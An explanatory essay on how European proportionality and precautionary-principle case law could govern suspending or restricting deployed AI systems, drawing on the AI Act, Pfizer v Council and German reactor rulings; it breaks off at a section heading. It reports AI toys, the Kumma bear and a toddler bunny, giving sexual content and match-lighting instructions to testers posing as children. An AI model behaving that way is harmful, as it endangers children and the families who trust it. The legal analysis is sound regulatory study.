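# Proportionality tests for deciding when to suspend or restrict a deployed AI system

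## The proportionality test and the measures it is applied to

European courts use the principle of proportionality to decide whether a public authority has gone too far. They apply it to statutes, police orders and product bans, and can apply it in the same way to measures an authority takes when a deployed AI system turns out to be dangerous. The test has four steps, and a measure that fails any of them is unlawful. The measure must serve a legitimate aim. It must be able to contribute to that aim (suitability). There must be no milder measure that would achieve the aim equally well (necessity). The burden must not be out of proportion to the benefit (balancing, or proportionality in the strict sense).

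The case of Kumma, a plush teddy bear with a speaker inside, shows what the steps involve. The Singapore company FoloToy sold the bear on its website for US$99. Its conversation came from GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's general-purpose models (models that can do a wide range of tasks and that other firms build into their products). In November 2025, researchers at the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, reported that the bear would discuss sexual fetishes and explain how to light a match. FoloToy's chief executive told CNN that he had withdrawn Kumma and the company's other AI toys and that an internal safety audit was under way, according to CP24's *Sales of AI enabled teddy bear suspended* (2025). OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) reported the same week that OpenAI had suspended FoloToy as a developer for violating its policies. FoloToy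 resumed sales after what it called "a full week of rigorous review, testing and reinforcement", according to Engadget's *FoloToy's AI teddy bear is back on sale*.

The toymaker and its supplier took these steps themselves. But suppose that a market surveillance authority in an EU country, which checks products already on sale, had received the PIRG report. It would have roughly five options. It could warn parents. It could restrict the bear, leaving it on sale but limiting its functions or its users, for instance by requiring a filter or a minimum age. It could suspend the bear, which is a temporary stop that may be lifted. It could order a withdrawal, which ends the supply but leaves bears already sold with their owners. Or it could order a recall, which under the EU's AI Act means having the system returned, taken out of service or disabled. News reports use these words loosely. For example,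 eNCA's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare* uses "recall" for a temporary stop to sales.

### Four questions about one bear

Protecting children from burns and from sexual talk is clearly a legitimate aim, and authorities rarely lose at this step. How they word the aim matters, though, because the later steps test the measure against it. If the aim is to stop this bear from explaining matches to a child, a better filter might be enough. If the aim is to keep chatbots out of small children's toys altogether, only a ban on the whole category will achieve it. Campaigners asked for roughly that in November 2026, when Fairplay, Alliance 4 Children and more than 150 other organisations and experts wrote to Amazon and eBay. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reported that Amazon took down toys from at least eight brands and said that sellers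 of AI toys need its approval in advance. A retailer can remove toys without proving that each one is dangerous, but a public authority that wanted the same result would have to defend the wider aim and show that assessing toys individually could not achieve it.

Suitability is a low bar because a measure only has to contribute to the aim, not solve the whole problem. A stop on sales passes because it keeps new bears away from new children, though it does nothing about the bears already sold. A warning on the box barely passes, because parents can read it even though toddlers can't. If the bears already in homes relied on FoloToy's access to OpenAI's model, OpenAI's decision to cut that access would have silenced them too, with the effect of a recall but without owners having to return the bears. Many AI products depend on a remote model in this way, which gives authorities an option they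 never had with lead paint.

Most of the argument is about necessity. PIRG acknowledged that young children were unlikely to prompt the bear with a word like "kink", so one could argue that a filter and an age label would protect almost every real user from the sexual content, and that stopping sales goes further than needed. That argument is harder to make about the matches, because a four-year-old may well ask where they are.

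The phrase "equally well" also causes difficulty. An authority has to choose the milder measure only if it works as well as the harsher one, and nobody can tell that from a language model's design. The model's answers vary from one conversation to the next, and the only evidence for the repaired bear was a week of testing by the firm that wanted to sell it. If the necessity step is read strictly, the authority is free to choose the harsher measure, because nobody has shown that the filter works equally well. A loose reading gives the manufacturer the benefit of the doubt, so the authority must try the filter first because it is milder. The readings differ over who bears the uncertainty about the milder measure.

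The last step is balancing, which weighs some weeks of one company's lost sales and families' loss of the toy against the risk that a child is burned. Nobody has measured the probability of that harm. An entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Teddy Bear Toy Pulled After Giving Harmful Instructions to Children* (2025), describes the toy as having given its instructions to children, but according to press accounts it gave them to researchers who were testing it. Courts have no agreed method for this weighing. They hardly need one for a short suspension, because little is lost and the authority can use the time to arrange independent testing of the bear. In a recall, the firm has to deal with every unit it ever sold, so the unknown probability starts to matter.

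So a suspension until independent tests are in, together with a warning to owners, would probably pass all four steps. A permanent withdrawal based on the November evidence is harder to defend, at least until the repaired bear fails a test. The British government now faces the same problem on a larger scale. In November 2026 it was investigating a plush bunny, marketed for toddlers, that had given sexualised answers to a campaigner posing as a child. Mortimer (2026) reports in *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny* that the bunny was one of at least 28 chatbot toys campaigners had found on sale in Britain with no evidence of safety testing. An authority would have less evidence against the others than it had against Kumma, because the lack of a test is a reason to demand one but only weak evidence that a particular toy is dangerous.

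### Where the test comes from

The oldest part of the proportionality test comes from police law. The Prussian General Code of 1794 gave the police the task of taking the "necessary" measures to keep public peace, security and order. In the late nineteenth century the Prussian Higher Administrative Court began to treat that word as a limit, so that an order was unlawful if it went further than the danger required. In 1911 the legal scholar Fritz Fleiner wrote that the police should not shoot at sparrows with cannons, a line German law students still learn. This was essentially a necessity test, and it left little room for asking whether a necessary measure might still impose too great a burden.

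Germany's Federal Constitutional Court applied the idea of proportionality to statutes in its pharmacy judgment of 1958. Bavaria allowed a new pharmacy only where the public needed one and the existing pharmacies would not suffer too much, and it had refused a pharmacist a licence on that basis. The court sorted restrictions on an occupation by severity. Rules on how people do the job are the mildest, personal qualifications for entering it come next, and conditions outside the applicant's control, such as local demand, are the harshest. The legislature has to use the mildest kind that works. To justify the harshest kind, it must show demonstrable or at least highly probable grave dangers to an outstandingly important public interest. Bavaria could not show this, because ordinary rules on the sale of medicines would protect public health well enough. This standard of evidence is a problem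 for AI, because a rare catastrophe is by definition not highly probable, so an authority that had to meet the standard could never act against one.

The Court of Justice of the European Union set out the standard EU wording of the test in *Fedesa* (C-331/88, 1990), a challenge to a ban on five hormones in livestock farming. Prohibitions had to be appropriate and necessary for a legitimate objective, the authority had to choose the least onerous of several appropriate measures, and the disadvantages could not be disproportionate to the aims. The traders argued that the ban was unsuitable because it would create a black market, unnecessary because information would calm consumers just as well, and excessive because of the money they would lose. The court rejected all three arguments and accepted that an important enough objective can justify even substantial financial losses for some traders,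 a principle that a company challenging an AI ban today will also face.

The European Court of Human Rights, which applies a separate treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights, developed a looser test. In *Sporrong and Lönnroth v. Sweden* (1982), the city of Stockholm had kept two properties under threat of expropriation for 23 and 8 years, and had banned building on them for even longer. The court asked whether Sweden had struck a "fair balance" between the general interest and the owners' rights, and found that the owners had carried an excessive burden. The court often does this overall weighing without first checking each milder alternative. The case is relevant to temporary measures because a stop that nobody reviews can become disproportionate just by continuing.

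### How closely a court checks

The four steps are the same everywhere, but the strictness of the check (the standard of review) varies and often decides the case. When the EU legislature makes a policy choice in a complex field, the Court of Justice intervenes only if the measure is manifestly inappropriate. The traders in *Fedesa* could therefore have been right about the black market and still lost, because the legislature's view was not obviously mistaken.

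Courts review administrative decisions in single cases more closely. EU courts leave complex technical assessments to the authority unless it has made a manifest error, but they check whether the facts are accurate and whether the evidence is reliable, complete and able to support the conclusion, as the Court of Justice set out in the merger case *Tetra Laval* (C-12/03 P, 2005). They are also strict about procedure. In *Technische Universität München* (C-269/90, 1991), the Commission followed the advice of an expert group and refused to exempt a university's imported Japanese electron microscope from customs duty. The court struck the decision down, partly because the experts did not know the relevant science and partly because the university had no chance to state its case. An authority that suspends an AI model on the advice of people who have never tested one would be open to a similar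 challenge. Orders by national authorities go to national courts first, and some of these review decisions even more closely. German administrative courts, for example, ordinarily re-examine both the facts and the law.

Limits on fundamental rights can bring the strictest review. Under Article 52(1) of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, any limitation must be provided for by law, respect the essence of the right, be necessary, and genuinely meet an objective of general interest or the need to protect the rights of others. How strictly the Court of Justice reviews a limitation depends on the right and on the seriousness of the interference. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (C-293/12, 2014), it strictly reviewed a directive requiring bulk retention of phone and internet records and declared the whole directive invalid. The freedom to conduct a business, in Article 16 of the Charter, gets much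 less protection. In *Sky Österreich* (C-283/11, 2013), the court upheld a rule that made a broadcaster with paid exclusive football rights let competitors show short extracts for little more than the technical cost. AI providers will mostly rely on Article 16, sometimes together with freedom of expression.

EU lawmakers applied this test to AI when they amended the AI Act in July 2026 to ban systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. In recital 14 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they accept that the bans interfere with free expression and with business. They defend the bans on the grounds that they protect the rights of others, cover only realistic depictions of identifiable people, and require only "reasonable and adequate" precautions from providers whose systems were not built for such images. This is a decent argument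 for necessity, but the lawmakers address balancing only with the word "proportionate" at the end of the recital and don't explain what they weighed against what.

### A test that works in two directions

In all these cases somebody used the test against a public authority, and anyone affected by the authority's action can invoke it. When an authority orders a chatbot off the market, the provider can invoke proportionality. The court then examines the order, and a successful challenge keeps the system running. When a welfare office uses an algorithm to select claimants for investigation, the claimants can invoke proportionality too. The court then examines the use of the algorithm, and a successful challenge shuts it down.

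The authority must justify itself both when it restricts a company's system and when the state runs its own. If nobody knows how often a system makes a serious mistake, the doubt helps a company that runs it, because the authority must show that its order is needed. The same doubt counts against a system run by the state, which must show that it needs to interfere with people's rights. Courts can therefore treat a private system and a public one differently even if their error rates are identical. There are decent reasons for this, since a state can compel people in ways that a company cannot, but none of them depends on how dangerous the system is.

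Neither direction covers cases where an authority failed to protect a child because it did nothing. Human rights law addresses those cases separately, through the state's duty to protect people against threats to their lives and other rights, including threats from private companies. That duty is a much less precise standard, because a court can compare an order with a milder one, but when an authority has done nothing, the court has to decide which of many possible measures it should have taken.

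### The measures in the AI Act

The AI Act leaves most enforcement against AI systems to national authorities. In Germany, a law that came into force on 29 July 2026 gave a central role to the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator (Schäfer, *Bundesnetzagentur*). Articles 79 to 83 of the AI Act set out what such an authority can do.

| Article | Situation | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 79 | The system presents a risk and breaches the Act | The operator must fix, withdraw or recall it, within 15 working days at most. If it does not, the authority prohibits, restricts, withdraws or recalls the system provisionally |
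| 80 | The provider has classed its system as not high-risk, and the authority doubts this | The authority checks the classification. If it was wrong, the provider must meet the high-risk duties |
| 81 | Another member state or the Commission objects to a national measure | The Commission decides within six months of the notification. A justified measure obliges all member states to act; an unjustified one has to go |
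| 82 | A high-risk system complies with the Act but presents a risk anyway | The operator must remove the risk within a period that the authority may set. The Commission reviews the measure |
| 83 | Paperwork is missing or wrong, such as the CE marking or the registration | The provider must correct it. If it does not, the authority restricts, prohibits, withdraws or recalls the system |

Article 79 sets out most of the procedure, which starts with a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It borrows its notion of risk from EU product law, where a product "presents a risk" only if the potential harm exceeds what is reasonable and acceptable for its intended purpose, so some weighing takes place before the authority chooses a measure. The authority then evaluates the system, with particular attention to vulnerable groups, and turns to the operator first, as the European Commission's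 *Article 79* page describes. It steps in itself only if the operator fails to act. If no other authority objects to the provisional measure within three months, the measure counts as justified. This period is 30 days for practices that the Act prohibits outright. The European Commission's *Article 81* page also gives a shorter limit, 60 days, for the Commission's decision in a dispute over such a practice. An authority suspends a system by provisionally prohibiting it, though this is not called suspension, and must report the prohibition's duration to the Commission and the other member states.

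The European Commission's *Article 83*, the AI Act's rule on missing paperwork, requires measures to be "appropriate and proportionate", while Articles 79 and 82, which deal with actual danger, oddly require only that they be "appropriate". In practice this changes little, because the Act builds on Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance. Article 14 of that regulation (European Union, 2024, consolidated text) requires authorities to use all their powers proportionately, with regard to the "actual or potential harm". Because potential harm counts, an authority does not have to wait until someone is hurt.

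The regulation also turns the necessity step into fairly concrete rules. An authority may settle for warnings or conditions of sale only where the product is dangerous in certain circumstances or to certain users. Kumma might qualify if it is dangerous only to small children, but they are the toy's intended users. If the risk is serious, Article 19 instead requires the authority to ensure that the product is withdrawn or recalled where no other effective means exists, or that it is prohibited. Whether a risk is serious depends on the nature of the hazard and its likelihood. The existence of safer products is not a ground, so the authority cannot call Kumma a serious risk because ordinary teddy bears are safer.

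Under Article 18, the authority must state the exact grounds for its measure, tell the company what remedies it has, and give the company at least 10 working days to be heard before acting. FoloToy's suspension, from safety audit to relaunch, took about a week by the company's own account, so an authority following this timetable would still have been waiting for the company's comments when the bear went back on sale. In urgent cases, the authority may act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review its decision. For software that changes weekly, authorities would probably need this exception more often than the ordinary procedure.

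Since the 2026 amendments, the European Commission's AI Office has had exclusive competence over providers whose AI system runs on their own general-purpose model, and over AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. The amended text at artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the Office the same powers as a national authority, and companies keep their Article 18 rights against it. ChatGPT is in the first group because OpenAI makes both the model and the product. National authorities remain responsible for Kumma because the bear and the model come from different firms, and the amendments leave AI in toys to those authorities in any case. The Commission has separate powers over the general-purpose models themselves.

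### Safe on paper, dangerous in use

Most product law checks a product against requirements, but the European Commission's *Article 82* also lets an authority act when a high-risk system complies with the Act and "nevertheless presents a risk" to health, safety, fundamental rights or other public interests. The authority must first consult the national body responsible for fundamental rights, and then require the operator to ensure that the system "no longer presents that risk".

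This provision best fits AI systems that fail in ways no requirement covers. It also gives a provider its best proportionality argument, because the provider has done everything the law requires and the authority is demanding more based on its own assessment. The wording sharpens this conflict because, read literally, it requires the risk to disappear, and often only switching the system off would achieve that. A court would presumably interpret it in the light of Article 14 of Regulation 2019/1020, as a duty to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The Commission decides whether the national measure is justified, but unlike in Article 81 it has no fixed deadline, only a duty to act "without undue delay". A provider could wait a long time for an answer, and so could an authority that wants other countries to follow.

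Article 82 applies only to high-risk systems, a narrower class than the name suggests. The class covers the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring and border control. It also covers AI in products regulated under Annex I, mostly where an outside body has to assess the product before sale. Toys are on the Annex I list, but manufacturers can often assess their own toys, so it is doubtful whether a talking bear would qualify. An authority could still act against the bear under the toy safety rules and Regulation 2019/1020, which apply a simpler test of whether a product is liable to compromise the health or safety of its users.

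A bigger obstacle for now is that the same amending regulation postponed the high-risk duties, although Articles 79 to 83 have applied since 2 August 2026. It postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which cover which systems are high-risk, the requirements for those systems (risk management, data quality, documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy and security) and the obligations of the companies and public bodies that provide or use them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, these sections will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and the amending regulation sets 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The lawmakers say in the recitals that they postponed the duties because technical standards and national supervisory structures were late, which made compliance more burdensome than they had expected.

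An authority that opens an Article 79 case today can therefore check a system against the prohibited practices and the transparency rules, but not against the requirements on risk management or human oversight. Article 82 applies to high-risk systems, but the rules that define them do not apply yet, so on a plain reading it covers no systems before December 2027. Even after that, many older systems will not be covered, because the new duties apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date. However, providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.

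## An antibiotic banned before harm was proved: Pfizer v Council

The last two steps of the proportionality test depend on how large a risk is, but authorities often have to act before anyone knows. EU law deals with this through the precautionary principle, which lets authorities act against a risk before they have fully established that it is real and serious. The EU treaties mention the principle only for environmental policy and do not define it, so judges have had to work out what it allows. Much of the answer comes from the Court of First Instance's judgment in *Pfizer Animal Health / Consejo* (2002), known in English as *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (T-13/99). That court, now called the General Court, ranks below the Court of Justice.

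### The evidence on virginiamycin

For more than thirty years, farmers had mixed small doses of the antibiotic virginiamycin into the feed of pigs, poultry and calves so the animals would grow faster on less feed. Pfizer, which had a factory at Rixensart in Belgium, was the world's only producer. Nobody gave virginiamycin to people, but doctors did use closely related drugs. In France they had prescribed one of these, pristinamycin, for about thirty years, and the United States had recently approved another, Synercid. Both seemed likely to become more important because some dangerous hospital bacteria were growing resistant to vancomycin, the main treatment, and Synercid in particular might be the last drug that still worked against them.

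The fear was that virginiamycin in feed would breed resistant bacteria in the animals' guts, and that these bacteria, or their resistance genes, would reach people. Bacteria that resist one drug in a family can also resist the others (cross-resistance), so Synercid might fail when a hospital patient needed it. There was good evidence of resistance in the animals and of cross-resistance, but both sides accepted in court that nobody had proved that resistance passed from animals to people.

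Denmark banned the additive in January 1998. Its state veterinary laboratory conceded that the additive posed no serious risk to public health at the time, since Danish doctors did not use these drugs, but said they might need them later. The Commission asked its Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition for an opinion, and in July 1998 the committee disagreed with Denmark. It found no new evidence that resistance passed to bacteria in the human gut and saw no immediate risk to Danish patients.

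The committee also had figures showing low resistance. In France, after farmers had used virginiamycin and doctors had used pristinamycin for more than twenty years, only about 5% of staphylococci were resistant to pristinamycin. In an American survey of 1,000 strains of *Enterococcus faecium*, a gut bacterium that can infect weakened patients, 95 to 97% were still sensitive to Synercid. The committee thought it could not fully assess the risk until someone had measured how much resistance livestock pass on, but it was firmly convinced that the additive would do no harm in the meantime.

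Two findings, however, suggested a risk. Researchers had found resistant bacteria in a Dutch farmer with the same genetic fingerprint as the bacteria in his poultry, though the committee objected to generalising from one case. After the committee had given its opinion, Denmark submitted a study in which four scientists at its veterinary laboratory showed that a resistance gene could pass between near-identical strains of *E. faecium* in the guts of rats. The committee examined the study and said in a single sentence that it added nothing new. In December 1998 the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, still withdrew the authorisations of virginiamycin and three other antibiotics.

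### The evidence rule

Pfizer argued that the authorities had to show that harm was probable. Otherwise they would be asking for proof of zero risk, which no product can provide. The Council agreed that zero risk was the wrong standard, but it argued that once new evidence cast doubt on a product, its maker had to show that it was still safe. The Court of First Instance set out a rule that lies between these positions:

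- An authority may act while scientists are still unsure whether a risk exists or how large it is. It need not prove the risk or wait for harm to occur.
- It may not demand zero risk.
- It may not act on a "purely hypothetical" risk, meaning one that rests on conjecture that nobody has verified scientifically. The risk must be "adequately backed up by the scientific data available at the time".
- It must have a scientific risk assessment before it acts. The assessment can be incomplete if the data do not exist yet, but it must be as thorough as the circumstances allow, and the expert advice behind it must be excellent, independent and transparent.

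It is hard to tell a hypothetical risk from one that is merely unproved, though the court's distinction between a hazard and a risk helps a little. A hazard is anything that could cause harm, and virginiamycin was clearly one. Risk also depends on how likely the product's use is to cause harm, so experts have to say something about that probability even if they cannot quantify it. The experts in this case could not quantify it, and the court let the Council act on a plausible mechanism with partial evidence for most of its steps. This threshold is fairly low, but showing that harm is merely conceivable is not enough to meet it.

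The court treats the acceptable level of risk as a political decision for the authority, which takes into account how severe, extensive and reversible the harm could be. The authority can therefore act on a lower probability where the harm would be grave and permanent. As in *Fedesa*, the court checks this decision only for manifest error or misuse of power, but in return the authority must examine all the relevant evidence carefully and impartially.

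### Overruling the experts

The Council's weak point was that the EU's own expert committee had seen no immediate risk. At the hearing, the Council argued that the committee's opinion could not influence it because the committee advised the Commission. The court disagreed, since the Council had adopted the Commission's proposal without obtaining any other assessment. But the court also held that the committee's conclusions are not binding, because its members have scientific authority but no democratic responsibility, and scientific authority alone does not justify exercising public power. An institution that departs from such an opinion must give reasons that are at least as scientifically sound as the opinion.

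The Council met this standard mainly by using the committee's own analysis. The committee had confirmed the cross-resistance, noted that these bacteria commonly swap genes, and shared the general concern about a pool of resistance genes in livestock. It doubted that resistance passed to people under natural conditions but did not rule it out.

The court refused to treat the committee's single sentence about the rat study as a scientific opinion, because the committee had given no reasons. It also rejected discussions among member state representatives as a substitute, because their committee was a political body. But the court held that the Council could still rely on the study, because it had enough information to understand the study's limits. The Danish scientists had described their result as an indication, not proof, that such transfers happen in nature.

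On the same day, in *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), the Court of First Instance upheld the withdrawal of bacitracin zinc, another of the four antibiotics, although the institutions had not obtained the committee's opinion on it. The two judgments constrain an authority's reasoning more than its conclusions. In *Pfizer*, the committee and the Council had read much the same data but disagreed about how much uncertainty to tolerate while research continued. The court left that decision to the Council and declined to choose between the rival scientific views.

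### The argument for waiting

Once an authority has enough evidence to act, proportionality governs what it may do. The European Commission explained how the two fit together in its *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), which appeared after the ban but which the court used as a guide to the law that already applied in 1998. According to the Commission's press release on the document, measures should be proportionate to the chosen level of protection, non-discriminatory and consistent with similar measures. Authorities should also examine the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting, and review their measures as new data arrive. EUR-Lex's official summary, *The precautionary principle*, adds that an authority may require the producer to prove the absence of danger, but only after considering the individual case.

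A measure is suitable if it contributes to its aim, and removing a secondary cause of resistance does that. The obvious argument for Pfizer on suitability was therefore insufficient, even though specialists broadly agreed that the main cause of resistance in people was the overuse of antibiotics in human medicine.

Necessity was a closer question, because waiting for more research would have been milder for Pfizer. The Commission, the member states and the industry already had a surveillance programme with first results due in 2000, and the committee had said that the risk would not materialise before scientists could assess it properly. The court held that an authority may either wait for better research or act on what it has, depending on the level of risk it considers unacceptable. Waiting would have protected patients equally well only if the committee's prediction was right. If it was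 wrong, resistance could have spread during the research, and a later ban might not have reversed it. The Council's case was also stronger because the ban was provisional, with the regulation requiring the Commission to re-examine it by the end of 2000.

This is a reasonable answer to Pfizer, but the Council could have used it equally well to defend a decision to wait. The rule permits early action without requiring it, so regulators can still under-react.

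The court weighed the interests briefly. Because of the ban, Pfizer lost its European market for the additive and meat became more expensive to produce. The court noted that farmers could raise animals without antibiotic growth promoters, though at a higher cost, and followed *Fedesa* on the traders' financial losses. It weighed these effects against the possible loss of a last-resort medicine. Nobody had estimated how probable this loss was or how many patients it would affect, so the court ranked health above money instead of comparing amounts. That ranking works when a measure costs only money, but it gives much less guidance when the product itself protects health, as an AI system that detects tumours might. EU lawmakers later ended the use of all antibiotics as growth promoters from 2006.

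### Halting a measure while the case runs

A case like this takes years, and the measure normally stays in force until the judgment. A company that wants to halt the measure sooner must ask the president of the court for a suspension. The president can grant one only if the company shows that its case is plausible, that the matter is urgent because the company would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable damage before the judgment, and that the balance of interests favours a suspension.

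Pfizer applied in February 1999. The president refused on 30 June, the last day farmers could lawfully use virginiamycin in countries that had not already banned it. According to a press release from the Court of First Instance (1999), he found that Pfizer and the Council disagreed fundamentally about when precaution justifies withdrawing an authorisation, and that he could not examine the question thoroughly enough in urgent proceedings. A dispute of that kind is usually enough to establish a plausible case.

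Pfizer failed to show urgency. The president required a threat to the company's existence or an irrecoverable loss of market share, and financial loss alone was not enough. Pfizer could still sell the additive outside the EU, it had not shown that the Rixensart factory would close, and the ban was due for review. The balance of interests also went against Pfizer. The president could not rule out that resistant bacteria passed from animals to people, which would have very serious consequences, so public health took precedence.

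"Cannot be ruled out" is a weaker standard than "adequately backed up by the scientific data", so an authority can keep a measure in force during the proceedings on evidence that might not satisfy the court at final judgment. Pfizer's appeal against the refusal failed in November 1999, and the final judgment came in September 2002, more than three years after its European sales had ended. Even if Pfizer had won, it would have had to win back customers who had switched to other products.

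### Slimming drugs and pesticides

Drug makers won a similar dispute two months later, in *Artegodan v Commission* (T-74/00, 2002). The Commission had ordered the member states to withdraw their authorisations for several appetite suppressants, including amfepramone and phentermine. The court held that the authority bears the burden of proof when it withdraws an authorised medicine. It doesn't have to settle the scientific uncertainty, but it needs solid and convincing evidence that raises reasonable doubts about whether the medicine is safe or effective.

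The Commission did not have such evidence. The clinical data were the same as in 1996, when it had allowed the drugs to stay on the market for short courses of treatment. Since then, specialists had come to expect an obesity drug to produce lasting weight loss. In its press release, the Court of First Instance called this a "mere change in the consensus" on the drugs' efficacy, and it held that this could not justify a withdrawal without new data. In *Pfizer*, the Council could at least cite the Danish research, although it was weak.

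*Artegodan* is a less secure precedent than it looks, because the court ruled mainly on the ground that the Commission had no power to order the withdrawals. The Court of Justice upheld the result in 2003 on that ground alone and did not rule on the evidence.

The General Court decided two pesticide cases on 17 May 2018. In *Bayer CropScience v Commission* (T-429/13), the makers of three neonicotinoid insecticides challenged restrictions that the Commission had imposed in 2013 to protect bees. The European Food Safety Authority had identified risks to bees and gaps in the data. The court upheld the restrictions, holding that the Commission only had to show that new scientific knowledge had undermined the earlier finding that the substances met the conditions for approval. The Court of Justice dismissed Bayer's appeal in 2021 (C-499/18 P) and confirmed that precautionary action does not require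 an exhaustive risk assessment.

In *BASF Agro v Commission* (T-584/13), the General Court largely annulled similar restrictions on another insecticide, fipronil. The Commission's communication of 2000 required an examination of benefits and costs, and the court treated this as part of proportionality. The examination need not be a formal economic study, and the court accepted a fairly modest one in *Bayer*, but the Commission could not show that it had done any for fipronil. BASF won without having to prove that fipronil was safe or that the costs of the restrictions outweighed their benefits.

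### An AI system that has caused no serious harm so far

An authority that wanted to restrict an AI system on this basis would first have to show a risk, not just a hazard. The possibility that a chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon is a hazard. To show a risk, the authority would need some evidence that this chatbot gives useful help, that people can get the help despite the safeguards, and that it would add something to what they could find elsewhere. As in *Pfizer*, the authority would not need to prove every step, and it could accept weaker evidence because the harm would be so grave.

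The evidence in *Pfizer* also suggests what kinds of evidence would count for an AI system. A laboratory test in which a model misbehaves under artificial conditions resembles the rat study. The authority could use it to supplement an independent assessment, provided it understood the test's limits. A single real incident is more like the case of the Dutch farmer, an indication that later cases might confirm. If a similar model had failed elsewhere, the authority would need tests showing that the weakness carries over, as biologists had shown for cross-resistance. A purely theoretical argument, such as the claim that any sufficiently capable system will deceive its operators, would probably count as conjecture until tests on real systems supported it.

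An independent assessment of an AI model may be harder to get than one of virginiamycin was. Scientists could study resistant bacteria without Pfizer's help, but an AI model's provider often holds the most useful evidence about it, in internal tests and usage logs. The provider's own results alone would not meet the court's standard of independence. But under the communication of 2000, an authority can make the producer responsible for supplying the evidence needed for a full risk assessment.

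Most AI systems reach the market without prior authorisation. This somewhat strengthens the authority's position, because the court in *Pfizer* thought it particularly inappropriate to act on hypothetical risks where the law already required authorisation before sale. The authority still could not act on a hypothetical risk, though. *Artegodan* also suggests that an authority that raises its safety standard should not order an existing system off the market just because expert opinion has changed. With software, the authority can easily address this by running the new test on the old system, which would give it new data within days.

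Before it acts, the authority should also write down what the people who use the system would lose under the measure and what could happen if it did nothing. After *BASF*, even a short document is far better than none. The authority should set a review date as well, because a temporary restriction or suspension would be much easier to defend than a withdrawal with no end date.

These precedents concern farming, medicines and pesticides. A national court might review an order against an AI system more strictly. *Artegodan* describes the precautionary principle as protecting public health, safety and the environment. That would cover a biological weapon, but whether it covers damage to privacy or elections is less clear.

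An AI company could also have a better chance than Pfizer of halting a measure before judgment, if the court applied the same conditions. A start-up with a single product could show that a suspension threatened its existence, and even a large provider could argue that customers who switched to a rival would not come back. The company would still have to win on the balance of interests, and Pfizer lost on that condition because the president could not rule out a danger.

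## Reactors and a particle collider: German courts on very unlikely disasters

In *Pfizer*, scientists could study parts of the feared chain of events in rats, farmers and hospital bacteria. For reactor meltdowns, they rely mostly on calculation, because the worst accidents are too rare to provide much data. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht, had to decide how improbable a nuclear disaster must be before the state may let a company run the risk. The standard from its pharmacy judgment did not help, because nobody claimed that a meltdown was highly probable.

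### Kalkar and the limit of practical reason

In December 1972 the German authorities issued a first partial construction permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, near the Dutch border. This type of reactor produces plutonium as it generates power. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued to have the permit revoked. An appeal court thought parliament should have set more concrete criteria for such a reactor and referred the question to the Constitutional Court. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the operator took every necessary precaution "in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology".

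In the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the judges upheld this wording. Parliament could have referred to generally recognised technical rules, which lag behind new technology, or to the state of the art, which does not need general recognition. It went a step further and chose existing scientific knowledge, so the operator's duties grow as scientists learn more. Fixed rules would have been clearer, but the judges thought that they would hold safety back. (The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems refer to the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which is closer to the weaker German standards.)

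Science cannot reduce the probability of an accident to zero, however. The court reasoned that requiring the legislature to exclude every danger with absolute certainty would misjudge the limits of human knowledge and leave hardly any technology that could be licensed. Estimates based on "practical reason" have to be enough. If experts, by the best available science and technology, regard an accident as practically excluded, the remaining uncertainty is residual risk, which nobody can escape and all citizens have to bear as part of living in a technological society.

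The court set no numerical threshold for practical reason. It left the executive to decide which risks are acceptable, since the executive can adjust safety measures faster than parliament can. An accident that counts as residual risk today no longer does if scientists find a plausible way for it to happen. The court also said that parliament may have to reconsider its original decision if new developments call it into question. The Kalkar reactor never went into operation.

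### The sliding scale

The *Kalkar* judges also held that the more serious an accident's consequences would be, the lower its acceptable probability must be. This sliding scale comes from police law, where a danger exists once harm to a protected interest is sufficiently probable (Marburger 1981). The police usually judge this probability from everyday experience. Technical safety law needs a more refined version of the scale because everyday experience can't be used to predict reactor accidents, so experts have to forecast them, and because some technologies can do far more damage than others.

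Take an invented example with two hazards that have the same expected harm, which is the number of deaths multiplied by their probability:

| | Worn-out crane | Reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths if the accident happens | 1 | 10,000 |
| Probability in a year | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Expected deaths in a year | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Probability needed to act, fixed threshold | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Probability needed to act, proportional sliding scale | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

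With a fixed threshold of one in a hundred, the authority can stop the crane but not the reactor, even though both would cause the same number of deaths on average. On a proportional scale, the threshold for a reactor accident that kills 10,000 times as many people is 10,000 times lower, or one in a million. The probability of each accident is then ten times its threshold, so the authority can act against both.

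German courts hold that the threshold falls as the harm rises, but they have never committed themselves to this arithmetic or said how fast the threshold falls. A court could lower it faster than the table does if it considered one accident with 10,000 deaths worse than 10,000 accidents with one death each. For a disaster that killed all eight billion people on Earth, the proportional threshold would be about one in 800 billion, and no expert could show that a risk lies above or below that. The threshold therefore stops falling somewhere before this point, at the limit of practical reason. As a result, the law is most likely to treat the probability as residual for the same harms that would justify acting on the lowest probabilities.

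### Three months without Biblis

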